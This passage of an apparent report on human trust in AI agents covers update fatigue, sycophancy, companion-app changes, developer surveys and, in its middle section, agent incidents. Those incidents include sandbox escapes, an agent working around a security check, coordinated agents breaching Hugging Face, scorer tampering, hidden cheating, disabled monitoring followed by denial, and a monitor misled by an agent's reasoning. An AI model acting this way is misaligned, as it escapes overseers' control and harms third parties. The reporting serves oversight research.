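Both careful and careless supervision could produce that figure. Suppose an agent asks to take 1,000 actions, 50 of which it shouldn't take. A careful user refuses all 50, along with 20 harmless actions that look suspicious, and so accepts 93 per cent. A tired user who refuses 70 actions at random also accepts 93 per cent, but on average she stops only three or four of the bad ones. A test that slipped a few known bad actions into the requests could distinguish between these users. Participants in He and colleagues' experiment trusted flawed plans as readily as good ones,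 which suggests that some users would do poorly on such a test.

Fatigue could therefore explain part of the rise in auto-approval. A user who has clicked "approve" several thousand times may decide that the clicks do little to protect her, even if she trusts the agent no more than she did at first. Fatigue is a weaker explanation for the rise in interruptions, because someone who had stopped paying attention should interrupt less. But these are averages, and they could combine some users who watch closely with others who have stopped looking.

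Anthropic responded with auto mode, in which another AI system decides whether to block an action. Users have fewer decisions to make, but they now depend on two systems that their supplier can update.

Anthropic's study of autonomy ended before Claude Code's decline in March and April 2026, so it can't show whether users give an agent less autonomy when it gets worse. The company has records that could show this, because a later analysis draws on about 400,000 sessions from October 2025 to April 2026, including the weeks when engineers were complaining. If users noticed the decline and adjusted to it, people who had used the tool before should have auto-approved less and corrected it more in those weeks.

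### Changes in behaviour and changes in ability

Complaints that a deployed model has become worse predate Claude Code. In 2023, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* They initially reported that the model's accuracy at recognising prime numbers had fallen from 97.6 to 2.4 per cent. The share of its programs that ran without editing fell from 52 to 10 per cent.

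Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, replied that a change in behaviour need not be a loss of ability. Every number in the original test was prime, so a model's score was simply how often it answered "prime". When they added composite numbers, the March version nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "not prime". The June version had also begun to put formatting marks around its code, which stopped the code from running unedited but didn't make the program wrong.

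The reply doesn't explain the whole effect, because GPT-4's accuracy still fell from 84 to 51 per cent when Chen, Zaharia and Zou later repeated the test with a mixture of prime and composite numbers. They attributed part of this fall to the model being less likely to follow an instruction to reason step by step, which is again a change in behaviour that lowers performance.

Whether an agent has lost an ability or only changed its behaviour matters to a user mainly when she decides what to do next. If it has lost the ability, she needs another agent. If only its behaviour has changed, she may get the old results back with a new instruction or one line of code that removes the formatting marks. Until she knows which has happened, the harm to her work can be the same. In Bansal's study, an incompatible update lowered players' earnings even though Marvin had become more accurate.

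### An update that users liked

Users don't always object when an agent becomes less trustworthy. On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version was noticeably more sycophantic. Besides flattering people, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

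OpenAI didn't announce the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. It finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25, and by Sunday it had concluded from user feedback and its own monitoring that something was wrong. It changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The restoration took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's tests had mostly looked good, and the few users who received the new version in a trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and relied on the users' reactions. The company also suspects that users' ratings helped cause the sycophancy, because it had begun to train the model partly on whether people gave its answers a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down.

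Suppose a user shows a chatbot ten business plans, three of which are sound. An honest version praises only those three, while a flattering version praises all ten. If she gives a thumbs-up each time it praises a plan, the flattering version gets more than three times as many, even though she can't use its praise to tell which plans are sound. She may even think it is more benevolent, because it seems to be on her side.

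Approval and use can therefore rise while trustworthiness falls. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement from the same week, blames too much attention to short-term feedback and acknowledges that ChatGPT's default personality affects how far people trust it. OpenAI promised to announce even subtle updates, explain their known limitations and treat behaviour problems as a reason to delay a release. The announcements may be the most useful to users, because someone who asked for advice on Saturday, April 26, had no reason to treat the answer differently from one she got a week earlier.

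### Replika's update of February 2023

Replika is an app that offers an AI companion for conversation, friendship or romance. On February 3, 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered the app to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content. Luka, the company that makes Replika, strengthened its age checks and removed erotic role play for users everywhere. In *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024) report that Luka didn't alert users to the removal. Users noticed immediately. Companions that used to flirt back now replied bluntly that they wanted to change the subject, and users didn't know why this had happened or how long it would last.

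De Freitas and colleagues analysed 12,793 posts from January and February in Reddit forums about Replika. Negative posts rose from 23 per day before the removal to 141 per day after it. People also posted much more overall, but the negative share still rose from about 25 to 38 per cent. The forums showed no such rise at the same time in 2022 or after another Replika update in June 2023, so the removal probably caused it.

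The number of posts mentioning refunds rose from 3 to 321, and the number containing terms related to mental health problems rose from 4 to 63. The researchers also read 100 of the posts their software had classified as sad. Sixty linked the sadness to a change in the companion, and 40 described losing the companion altogether. Forum posts overrepresent people with strong feelings, and a post about wanting a refund doesn't show that the user left. But the posts do show that the change meant more to some people than a missing feature.

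On March 24, Luka let anyone who had signed up before February 1 go back to the earlier version. To test whether such an offer helps, De Freitas and colleagues asked 320 users of AI companions to imagine an update in which their companion either stayed the same or became cold and rejected them, and the company either did or didn't offer a way back. The users then rated how much they would mourn the original, from 0 to 100.

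| Imagined update | No way back | Option to restore the original |
|---|---|---|
| Companion stays the same | 8 | 16 |
| Companion becomes cold | 51 | 39 |

The option to restore the old version reduced mourning after a bad change but didn't come close to eliminating it. It also increased mourning slightly when nothing had changed, perhaps because the offer made people suspect a hidden difference. A developer that offers to undo an update should therefore also explain what the update did.

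In another experiment, 302 users imagined that their companion had improved. When it only understood language better, they rated it as more capable but expected to mourn the original somewhat more than users whose companion hadn't changed (21 points against 14). When its new abilities also let it talk to thousands more people and fall in love with many of them, expected mourning rose to 40. People may be poor at predicting how much they would grieve after an imaginary update. Still, the results suggest that some users would regret an update even if they agreed that it was an improvement.

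De Freitas and colleagues attribute these reactions to a loss of identity continuity, meaning that the user no longer sees the companion as the same one. They argue that continuity makes trust possible by letting people predict how a companion will react. When a companion becomes cold overnight, its user both loses something she valued and can no longer rely on what she knew about it.

### The two removals of GPT-4o

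On August 7, 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, which had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, with GPT-5, and most users lost access to the old model. OpenAI presented GPT-5 as its most advanced model and had GPT-4o write its own eulogy during the launch demonstration. Users protested under the hashtag #Keep4o, and within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examined 1,482 English-language posts on X from August 6 to 14. About 13 per cent described GPT-4o as part of the poster's work, for example as a partner in a creative business. About 27 per cent expressed a personal attachment, and 6 per cent did both. One user had named the chatbot Rui and wrote that without GPT-4o, "he's not Rui".

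Lai also found that people who felt coerced appealed to users' rights more often. Of the 31 posts that used words such as "forced" or "imposed", 16 made this appeal, compared with about 15 per cent of the rest. These posts were no more likely than the others to use the language of grief and friendship. The sample is small and the pattern could have other causes, but it suggests that people can resent how a company makes a change separately from what they lose by it.

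The posts came from only 381 accounts, so a few determined people could account for much of the protest. Lai looked only at posts in English, but attachment to GPT-4o wasn't limited to English speakers. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) quotes a Japanese user who compared the old model to a friend and had cried all morning over losing it.

GPT-4o's return did not fully restore what users had lost. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, recounts that in late September the head of ChatGPT confirmed that the system could switch to another model in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had chosen. OpenAI had announced a version of this policy earlier that month. Users who relied on GPT-4o for emotional support were most likely to be switched during the conversations that mattered most to them. They also had more trouble interpreting a cold reply,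 because it might come from GPT-4o or from its substitute.

On January 29, 2026, OpenAI (2026) gave users 15 days' notice that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT. It explained that it had restored the model the previous summer because some paying customers needed more time to adapt their work and preferred GPT-4o's style. Fortune (2026) reports that when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, appeared on a live podcast shortly before the retirement, the hosts received thousands of messages about GPT-4o. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* confirms that the model left ChatGPT on February 13 as planned, though developers could still use it through OpenAI's API. A month later, the company also retired GPT-5.1.

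OpenAI's main justification for retiring GPT-4o was low use. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026), the company said that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day. However, since August only paying customers could choose it, and they had to select it themselves. If one user in 20 pays, 0.1 per cent of all users is 2 per cent of those who had the choice. Applied to the 500 million weekly users that OpenAI reported in April 2025, 0.1 per cent would be half a million people.

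Advance notice helps people who need time to move their work, but it may do little for people who are attached to a model. Anthropic gave users of three Claude 3 models about two months' notice before cutting off access. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* reports that mourners still held a funeral, with eulogies and a mock resurrection, in San Francisco less than two weeks before GPT-5's launch.

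### Attachment and trust

Attachment is an emotional bond with a particular agent, which makes losing that agent painful even if something else could do its job. Attachment can exist without trust, and trust without attachment. For example, a person can be attached to an AI companion but never follow its financial advice, while a company can trust its payroll software even though no one there would be upset if it were replaced by a new version.

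Lost trust and grief call for different responses from a developer. A Claude Code user who had lost trust in March could regain it by seeing the tool write good code again, and a rival tool that wrote equally good code would have served her just as well. Evidence that GPT-5 was better at most tasks wouldn't have helped the owner of Rui. Someone grieving for a companion may want it restored, or at least the chance to say goodbye, but she doesn't need to be persuaded that its replacement is reliable.

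Research on GPT-4o doesn't always separate trust from emotional attachment. Wu collected 61,846 posts with the #keep4o hashtag from August 2025 to March 2026. Of the posts that gave a reason for keeping the model, 37 per cent fell into a category called "Trust and Relational Continuity", which covers trust, emotional support, a sense of safety and the loss of a relationship. The figure therefore doesn't measure how many people trusted GPT-4o's answers to be correct. The reason was the model's style or the quality of its responses in another 31 per cent, and the lack of an equally good alternative in 28 per cent.

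*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) goes too far when it suggests that research on companion apps supports reading the protest as grief, "not a rational assessment of capability loss". Lai's creative professionals had built their work around GPT-4o, and some of the users whom *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026) paraphrases had specific complaints, such as that GPT-5 pretended to have read a story. Such a complaint may be wrong or unrepresentative, but it is about the model's ability and integrity. The same person can grieve for the old model and have good reasons to distrust the new one.

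People may also trust an agent and its maker to different degrees. The most common theme Wu found, in 15 per cent of the posts clear enough to analyse, was how OpenAI had handled the dispute and whether users could trust the company. *What Happens When an AI Companion “Dies”?*, a forum summary of a paper from the MIT Media Lab, describes users of companion apps who separate the companion from the company that runs it. Some believe their companion still exists but the company has trapped or censored it. If an update makes the agent behave badly, these users might trust the company less but stay as attached to the agent.

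This split can encourage overtrust. If a user blames every bad reply on the company's interference, she cannot learn that the agent itself was unreliable. She may also follow a restored version more readily than she should because she is relieved to have it back. OpenAI had withdrawn one version of GPT-4o because it flattered people, and had replaced it months before the protest.

Users' grief deserves attention even when it is not evidence about their trust. *Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships* (2026) describes a study of 30 disruptions to AI companions on several platforms. Expressions of anxiety, stress, grief and suicidal feelings on Reddit rose immediately after the disruptions, and several of these reactions were worse where users had little support during the transition. A developer with very good reasons to withdraw an unsafe companion could still owe its users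 an explanation, notice and help finding other support.

### Reliance without trust

Usage records measure reliance directly, and over far longer periods than an experiment can. They can show that a person stopped checking an agent's work, started again or cancelled a subscription, but not why. A user who leaves auto-approval on after an update may trust the new version, be too busy to review its work, or not know that anything has changed. Lee and See's distinction between trust and reliance therefore applies to usage records as much as to laboratory experiments, however many sessions the records cover.

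Whether users stay with a service is also weak evidence of whether they trust it. Only 2 per cent of the posts in Wu's analysis were mainly about switching to another model or finding some other way to continue. Lai suggests that many protesters felt they couldn't leave, because ChatGPT was central to their work and they believed that their companion existed only there. OpenAI's records would show most of them as still using ChatGPT after GPT-5's launch.

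Developers could learn more from their records if they also asked users what they expect of the tool. When a user turns on auto-approval, the tool could occasionally ask how many of its next ten tasks she expects it to complete correctly. If she answers nine and it completes six, she trusts it too much. If she turns on auto-approval but expects only five, she is relying on the tool without much trust, perhaps because she is tired of clicking. After an update, developers could tell a random half of a group of users what had changed, then ask the whole group again, which would show whether an announcement helps people adjust their expectations. OpenAI already gives new versions to small groups of users before a full release, so a developer could run such a test with little new engineering.

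## Incidents in which AI agents exceeded their authority

In the first half of 2026, OpenAI began limited internal use of a model that could work on its own for very long periods. The model, which had disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture in geometry, did several things that nobody had authorised. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused access, changed the model and its supervision, and then restored limited access.

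This was trust repair by an institution, which had to decide whether to depend on its own agent again, and on what terms.

### A pause and a conditional return

In one test, the model entered a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and found a significant improvement. Its instructions were to report results only in the company's internal chat. Instead, it spent about an hour finding a way out of its restricted environment, then published the results on a public website, following the contest's rules.

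Earlier models had given up and gone back to the user when they met such restrictions. Someone who had worked with them would reasonably have expected a blocked agent to stop, and might have relied on that without thinking of it as a safeguard. The new model was more persistent, which made it better at hard problems but also meant that a blocked agent might not stop.

OpenAI quickly withdrew the publication but couldn't undo the disclosure, because other entrants had already seen the method and used it in a series of record-breaking entries. The disclosure may have done little harm.

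In another case, the model was working on a problem that other systems had already solved, and it tried to obtain their private solutions. When a security check blocked it, it worked around the check and told the user it was doing so. The model stated its intent accurately, but that protects a user only if she is reading at the time, which is unlikely during a task that lasts for days. OpenAI's explanation is that each step can look acceptable while the whole sequence produces a result nobody would approve. This resembles the drift that Lou and colleagues warned about.

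Before restoring access, OpenAI turned the failures into new tests. It also trained the model to retain its instructions better during long tasks, which suggests that some of the failures happened because the model lost track of them. That can't explain the second case, in which the model recognised that it was avoiding a check. For such cases OpenAI added a monitor that follows the whole task and can pause it and alert the user. She can let the model continue if the alarm is false. The user still has the authority to decide, but the monitor largely determines when she uses it.

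OpenAI then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. In one of the missed cases, the model issued a command that would have stopped every process it was allowed to stop, but the command timed out. The attempt is better evidence of what the model might do next time than the mild outcome is.

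The replay was also an easy test, because OpenAI had designed the safeguards in response to failures like these. The weeks of use that followed are stronger evidence. OpenAI reported no serious circumvention in that time, but did not report the number of sessions. If there were 300, for example, the true rate of serious violations could still be as high as 1 per cent at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, or 2 per cent if the monitor detected only half of them.

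Like RescueBot's reduced authority, the monitor let OpenAI rely on the model again while trusting it less than it did at first.

### An attack nobody ordered

On July 20, OpenAI connected its own agents to an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents were taking a test of hacking skill with reduced safeguards. They had permission to attack the test's target software while working separately and without internet access. Instead, they set up a shared message board, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI already monitored most of its internal coding agents, but not the agents in this test. It later found that its current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach.

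OpenAI had missed an earlier chance to stop the agents. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who handled a security incident on July 5 didn't know how significant that discovery was. Staff repaired the affected service, which also wiped the message board, and restarted the tests. By July 8 the agents had built a new board. In Kox, Hennekens and colleagues' terms, OpenAI had treated the agents' choice as an error, because it fixed the software but gave them no reason to behave differently. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company failed to act on several warning signs.

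Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did, and disclosed it on July 16, three days before an OpenAI alert led to an investigation. Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI discovered it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

Two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, worked at OpenAI for a total of six days to investigate the agents' motives (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). Greenblatt's (2026) summary, which has the same title, reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board between July 7 and 13, and about 700 joined the attack. The most common motive in their written reasoning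 was to learn how the test's scorer worked so that they could trick it or tamper with it. Agents also tried to hide their cheating in the records, but only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

The agents were thus working towards a passing score, while OpenAI was trying to measure what they could do. These goals seldom conflict when an agent can solve its task honestly. But OpenAI found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks (22 per cent), and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the board. An agent's good record on tasks it can do is therefore weak evidence of how it will behave when it is stuck. The attack didn't help in this case, because OpenAI's scorer didn't run the check that had prompted it.

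Some agents refused to take part in the attack. Another hesitated because it thought the attack was unauthorised, then went ahead when a fellow agent sent it the message "GO", which it treated as authorisation. Requiring agents to ask before acting is of little use if they will accept permission from anyone.

### Permission and belief

Ten days later, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real systems during three hacking tests built by an outside partner. Anthropic has since found a fourth case, from January. According to the prompts, Claude had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given it access. The prompts also didn't list which systems Claude could attack, so the humans had never clearly set the limits of its authority.

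Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because Claude had regularly referred to the real internet as a simulation. It later withdrew this explanation, and said it should not have made strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said. Its researchers had rerun parts of the incidents while changing the evidence in front of the model:

- Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the test allowed the attack. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised it, the model attacked significantly less often.
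- Claude Mythos 5 kept attacking even when they made it clearer that the internet was real. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.
- An internal research model had stopped its attack as soon as it realised that its target was real. In most of the reruns, however, it carried on.

Clearer instructions might be enough to justify more trust in Opus 4.7, but probably not in Mythos 5. The third result suggests that it is risky to judge an agent by a single incident, since the model that seemed most responsible had partly been lucky. Anthropic also found that a monitor that read Mythos 5's reasoning would have missed its attack, because the monitor concluded from that reasoning that nothing real was at stake. A supervisor who relied on the agent's own account could make the same mistake.

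According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company responded by pausing outsiders' hacking tests of unreleased models and, briefly, its own. For several weeks, it also paused higher-risk training environments, the simulated tasks on which models practise. By August 31, both kinds of test were running again and most of the training had resumed. Some environments remained paused until a person had reviewed them, and others until Anthropic had a better version of the program that monitors for escape attempts.

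Outside testers now have to confirm that a task is solvable, state what is in scope and end any run that goes beyond it. They should also phrase limits as instructions rather than descriptions. An agent told that it has no internet access may conclude that a working connection is part of the simulation. An instruction not to use the internet still applies if the connection is real.

These terms depend on people taking warnings seriously. Anthropic found that its human reviewers had sometimes dismissed justified warnings about flawed training environments as false positives. Users of OpenAI's long-horizon monitor have to make a similar decision.

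### Authority restored in stages

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for its latest models intended for release. It resumed work in stages. In August, it reported that many tasks involving Astra, its most capable line of models, were still on hold until it could move them to more secure systems, and that safety research would move first. For the most severe alerts, staff must now pause the agent's work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Previously, the agent would probably have been allowed to keep working if staff were unsure.

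This didn't prevent another incident in September, when a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the company then had teams of agents try to escape from their restricted environments. The agents found several ways out, and OpenAI made repairs before it resumed training on October 1, this time without internet access. This was a better test than the replay in July because the agents could find weaknesses that nobody had thought of.

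But OpenAI was still judging its own repairs. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) notes that METR and Redwood had themselves found weaknesses in an earlier review, including one that could have left hundreds of an agent's actions unmonitored. OpenAI told them it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that within a week of resuming training, OpenAI had found two agents that treated routine instructions as permission to weaken monitoring, and that one of them then denied doing so. Monitoring can't justify restoring an agent's authority if the agent can switch the monitoring off.

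In late September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Unlike Claude Code users in March, customers therefore did not have to find out for themselves whether to trust the model.

OpenAI has also begun to argue for general rules. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to document a structured safety argument before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, sets out separate safeguards for research, internal use and public release. Such rules would make it harder to restart work after a narrow technical fix, as OpenAI did on July 8, but only if someone is willing to reject a weak argument.

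### Late discoveries and missing rates

Developers often learned of incidents long after they happened. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI classed two of the four as critical but took months to discover or disclose them. *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI* (Financiarul) adds that all four took place in June and that OpenAI found three of them only in August or September. In one, a model downloaded 24 years of hospital-bed data from a government website that had first refused its request. The AI system grading the model's answers didn't consistently report the unauthorised access. In another, a model reasoned that a stranger's cryptocurrency was probably abandoned and used it to pay for something it needed.

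The owners of the data and the money had never chosen to depend on these agents and didn't know they were vulnerable to them. Until a developer tells them what happened, they can't protect themselves or decide how far to trust that developer in future. By late October, OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* quotes a company statement that there was no clear standard yet for reporting misalignment.

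The totals are hard to compare without a standard. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, 25 of which involved both overreach and deception. OpenAI's own page listed 19 incidents in October. California has sued the company, and YAC News' *California says OpenAI lost control of its AI agents* (2026) reports 80 or more alleged losses of control. These cases show that agents diverge from what people want, sometimes seriously, but the totals don't measure how often this happens.

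An incident rate can mislead even when the total number of runs is known. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests in which Claude might have reached the internet. It found three incidents comprising six runs, or about one run in 23,500. When Anthropic recreated the conditions of the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation, that model took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 per cent of the time. The rate in the search is low partly because most of the tests gave Claude little occasion to overstep, while the simulation rates come from a situation designed to tempt the models. None of these rates measures how often Claude will exceed the authority an ordinary user gives it.

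Most of the evidence also comes from the companies whose agents were at fault. These companies decide what to search for, what to publish and how to rate its severity. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that developers keep activity logs, system documentation and information about an agent's tools so that investigators can use them. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR also wants outside experts to be able to run the models and analyse their training data. METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded the safeguards and the planned repairs from the investigation. Its broader agreement with Anthropic gives METR eight weeks of access, which the two can extend, and transcripts from outside the period of the incidents.

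The pauses also reflect organisations' decisions, which can differ from what the people in them believed. A company may resume training because it has better evidence of safety, or because the delay has become too expensive. OpenAI's decision to restore its long-horizon model does not show whether a given researcher would have left it running overnight or checked every step.

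## Interviews and surveys

For *The complex relationship of AI ethics and trust in human–AI teaming* (2023), Lopez, Textor and colleagues interviewed 14 US Air Force pilots about autonomous teammates, trust and ethics. The pilots saw themselves as parents of a machine that was still developing.

### Pilots as parents

The pilots said they would feel responsible for the behaviour of a machine that was still developing, and might still trust it if it acted unethically. They would probably lose trust in it if it acted that way once they felt it had matured.

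Pilots may expect so little of an immature machine that they have little trust to lose. Or they may trust it but see a bad act as part of learning, and so as weak evidence of how it will behave later. Pilots who expect little would watch the machine closely, but those who excuse bad acts as learning might give it too much freedom.

Most experiments start with a finished agent, such as the unethical AI teammate that participants judged over three missions. If the pilots described themselves accurately, the same act could damage trust a lot or very little, depending on how mature people think the agent is. An experiment that doesn't vary or measure perceived maturity will average the two reactions.

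Updates make an agent's maturity hard to judge. A user who treats every new version as a beginner may go on excusing its mistakes for years, and a developer could encourage this by calling the product a preview. The comparison with parents also fits less well, because parents have some influence over how a child turns out, while a pilot may have none over the next update. The pilot could still end up feeling responsible for the developer's choices.

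To trust a mature machine again after an unethical act, the pilots would want to understand how it had reached its decision, though they doubted they could. Lopez and colleagues describe a dilemma in which a young machine can't bear moral responsibility and an advanced one may be too complex to understand. The pilots would also expect the machine to indicate that it was improving or planned to improve, but such a statement of intent needs supporting evidence. In *Exploring the Relationship Between Ethics and Trust in Human-Artificial Intelligence Teaming*, focus groups discussed a simulated teammate that had committed ethical violations and then apologised for or denied them. Neither response repaired participants' trust, although they felt they could still trust the teammate to perform tasks.

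Fourteen interviews can show that some pilots think this way, but not how many. Even if the 14 were a random sample and had all agreed, as many as 19 per cent of pilots could disagree, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. A random sample of 14 would also have a 23 per cent chance of missing a view held by one pilot in ten. The pilots were mostly predicting their own reactions, which people often do badly. To test the prediction, researchers could give two groups the same agent, describe it to one group as newly trained and to the other as fully tested, and compare the groups' trust after it commits the same unethical act.

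Lushenko (2024) reports in *Trust but verify* that US service members' trust in partnering with AI depended on a machine's technical specifications, its perceived effectiveness and regulatory oversight. Maturity is not among these factors, though a more effective machine may also seem more mature. The idea of a machine as a child is the sort of thing people mention when they can talk freely, and a questionnaire with fixed answers would probably miss it.

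### Expert surveys from 2023

Two small surveys from March 2023 are now mainly of historical interest. The company Sonalysts wanted to build a simulated task for research on human-AI teams and asked experts what it should contain. *Improving the State of the Art for Training Human-AI Teams* (McCarthy, Asiala and colleagues, 2023) reports the first survey, for which the company invited 13 of its own employees with military backgrounds. Twelve completed it. For the second survey, reported separately by McCarthy and colleagues, the company invited 19 researchers from universities and government laboratories. Eleven answered part of the survey and eight answered all of it.

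The sample is so small that one military expert makes up 8 per cent of it. The surveys were also about what a test environment should include. For example, the researchers rated whether autonomous teammates must seem cognitively similar to humans, and whether they must be able to establish and maintain common ground with their teammates. Someone could strongly agree that a simulator needs such an agent but be unwilling to depend on one.

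When Sonalysts asked 12 military experts about teams in a planned US system for joint command, six described them as hierarchical. Three more thought that team members mostly worked in parallel under a clear director, and the other three didn't know enough to say. Sonalysts assumed that agents would eventually work with people as peers, but an agent that joined either kind of team as a peer would still have someone above it.

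McCarthy and colleagues also reproduce the National Academies committee's research timetable, which put training to calibrate people's expectations of autonomous teammates six to ten years away, though many people were using agents at work well before then.

### What developers mean by trust

Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, runs a much larger survey every year. Its *Developer Survey 2025* (2025) asked developers how much they trusted "the accuracy of the output from AI tools" in their work. Of the 33,244 people who answered, 33 per cent trusted it, including 3 per cent who trusted it highly, and 46 per cent distrusted it.

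A year later, the company asked how much they trusted "the output from AI tools or AI agents" and offered a new set of answers. Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) gives the responses of 14,304 people:

| Answer in 2026 | Share |
|---|---|
| I trust it when I can easily verify the output | 48.0% |
| I trust it for many tasks, but not important work decisions | 16.3% |
| I trust it for low-risk work tasks only | 16.3% |
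| I do not trust it for most work tasks | 12.3% |
| I trust it for many tasks, including important work decisions | 6.6% |
| Not sure / I do not use AI tools | 0.5% |

Stack Overflow reported that 87 per cent of developers had some trust in AI's output in 2026, up from 31 per cent in 2025, although its own 2025 results give 33 per cent. The 87 per cent combines the four answers that begin "I trust it", including trusting it when the result is easy to check. A developer who distrusted AI's accuracy in 2025 could choose that answer in 2026 and be counted in the increase without having changed her mind.

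Someone who checks everything is hardly vulnerable to the AI's mistakes. If we leave out people who trust AI only when they can verify its output or when little is at stake, 23 per cent remain. Seven per cent trust it with important decisions. The same answers could therefore be reported as 87, 23 or 7 per cent, depending on what we count as trust. Developers may also overestimate how well they can check the AI's output.

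The two surveys also seem to have reached different people. In 2025, nearly as many people answered the question about trust as the question about use, so most of the fifth of respondents who didn't use AI must have answered both. In 2026, only 74 people said they were unsure or didn't use AI tools. This difference matters because frequent users trust AI more. Stack Overflow (2026) reports that in the 2025 survey, 49 per cent of daily users trusted AI, compared with 30 per cent of weekly users. Daily users made up 47 per cent of that sample and weekly users 18 per cent. Counting only these two groups would have raised reported trust from 33 per cent to about 44 per cent.

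Stack Overflow's question about general attitudes changed less. *Getting ready for 2026 results* (2026) reports that 72 per cent of respondents had a favourable view of AI tools in 2024 and 60 per cent did in 2025. In 2026 the share was 62 per cent. The share who were very favourable rose from 23 to 32 per cent between 2025 and 2026. However, the next answer down had changed from "favorable" to "somewhat favorable", which may have led some people who would have chosen "favorable" to choose "very favorable" instead.

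None of these samples represents developers in general. The 2026 survey ran from June 23 to August 5 and received 30,903 valid responses from 169 countries, according to Libnanews' *Developers* (2026). Stack Overflow recruits volunteers mainly through its own website, blog and email list, so people who use the site often are more likely to take part, according to Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026). The survey may therefore miss programmers who now ask an AI everything they used to ask Stack Overflow.

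### Leaving work to an agent

Stack Overflow's 2025 survey defined AI agents as software that can work "with minimal to no direct human intervention", and 31 per cent of respondents used them at work. In a smaller survey in April 2026, the figure was 59 per cent. JetBrains, which makes programming tools, surveyed more than 15,000 professional developers between May and July that year. @IT's *「毎日使う68％」 AIコーディングエージェントの現在地 プロフェッショナル開発者1万5000人に聞いた* (2026) reports that 90 per cent of them used coding agents at work at least once a week. A few months of growth can hardly explain the gap between 59 and 90 per cent, so the two companies probably reached different kinds of developers or counted different things as agents.

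JetBrains also asked which tasks developers would be willing to leave to AI. This comes closer to measuring trust in an agent that acts without approval, because a person who hands over a task accepts some risk that the agent will do it badly. @IT's *AIエージェントを使いこなす開発者ほど「人間は不要になる」 75％が実感する“雇用の激変* (2026) gives the results:

| Task | Would leave it to AI, 2025 | Would leave it to AI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
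| Writing application logic | 18% | 50% |
| Writing tests | 55% | 75% |
| Restructuring existing code | 38% | 60% |
| Reviewing code, with no human reviewer | 33% | 43% |

A developer who lets AI write a program's logic can still review it before anyone uses it. If she also leaves the review entirely to AI, nobody may look at the code until something breaks. In the table, willingness to leave review entirely to AI rose by only ten points, while willingness to let AI write application logic rose by 32. The published figures don't show how many developers would accept both together, or whether they would let an agent delete files or run commands without asking, as Claude Code can under full auto-approval.

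Developers are even more cautious about systems that customers already use. According to Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 67 per cent of those who develop with AI use it to write code in areas they know, but only 20 per cent use it to deploy, operate or troubleshoot live systems. This fits Webb and Hunt's approach, since a mistake in a live system can hurt people before anyone notices it.

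### Why use can rise while trust falls

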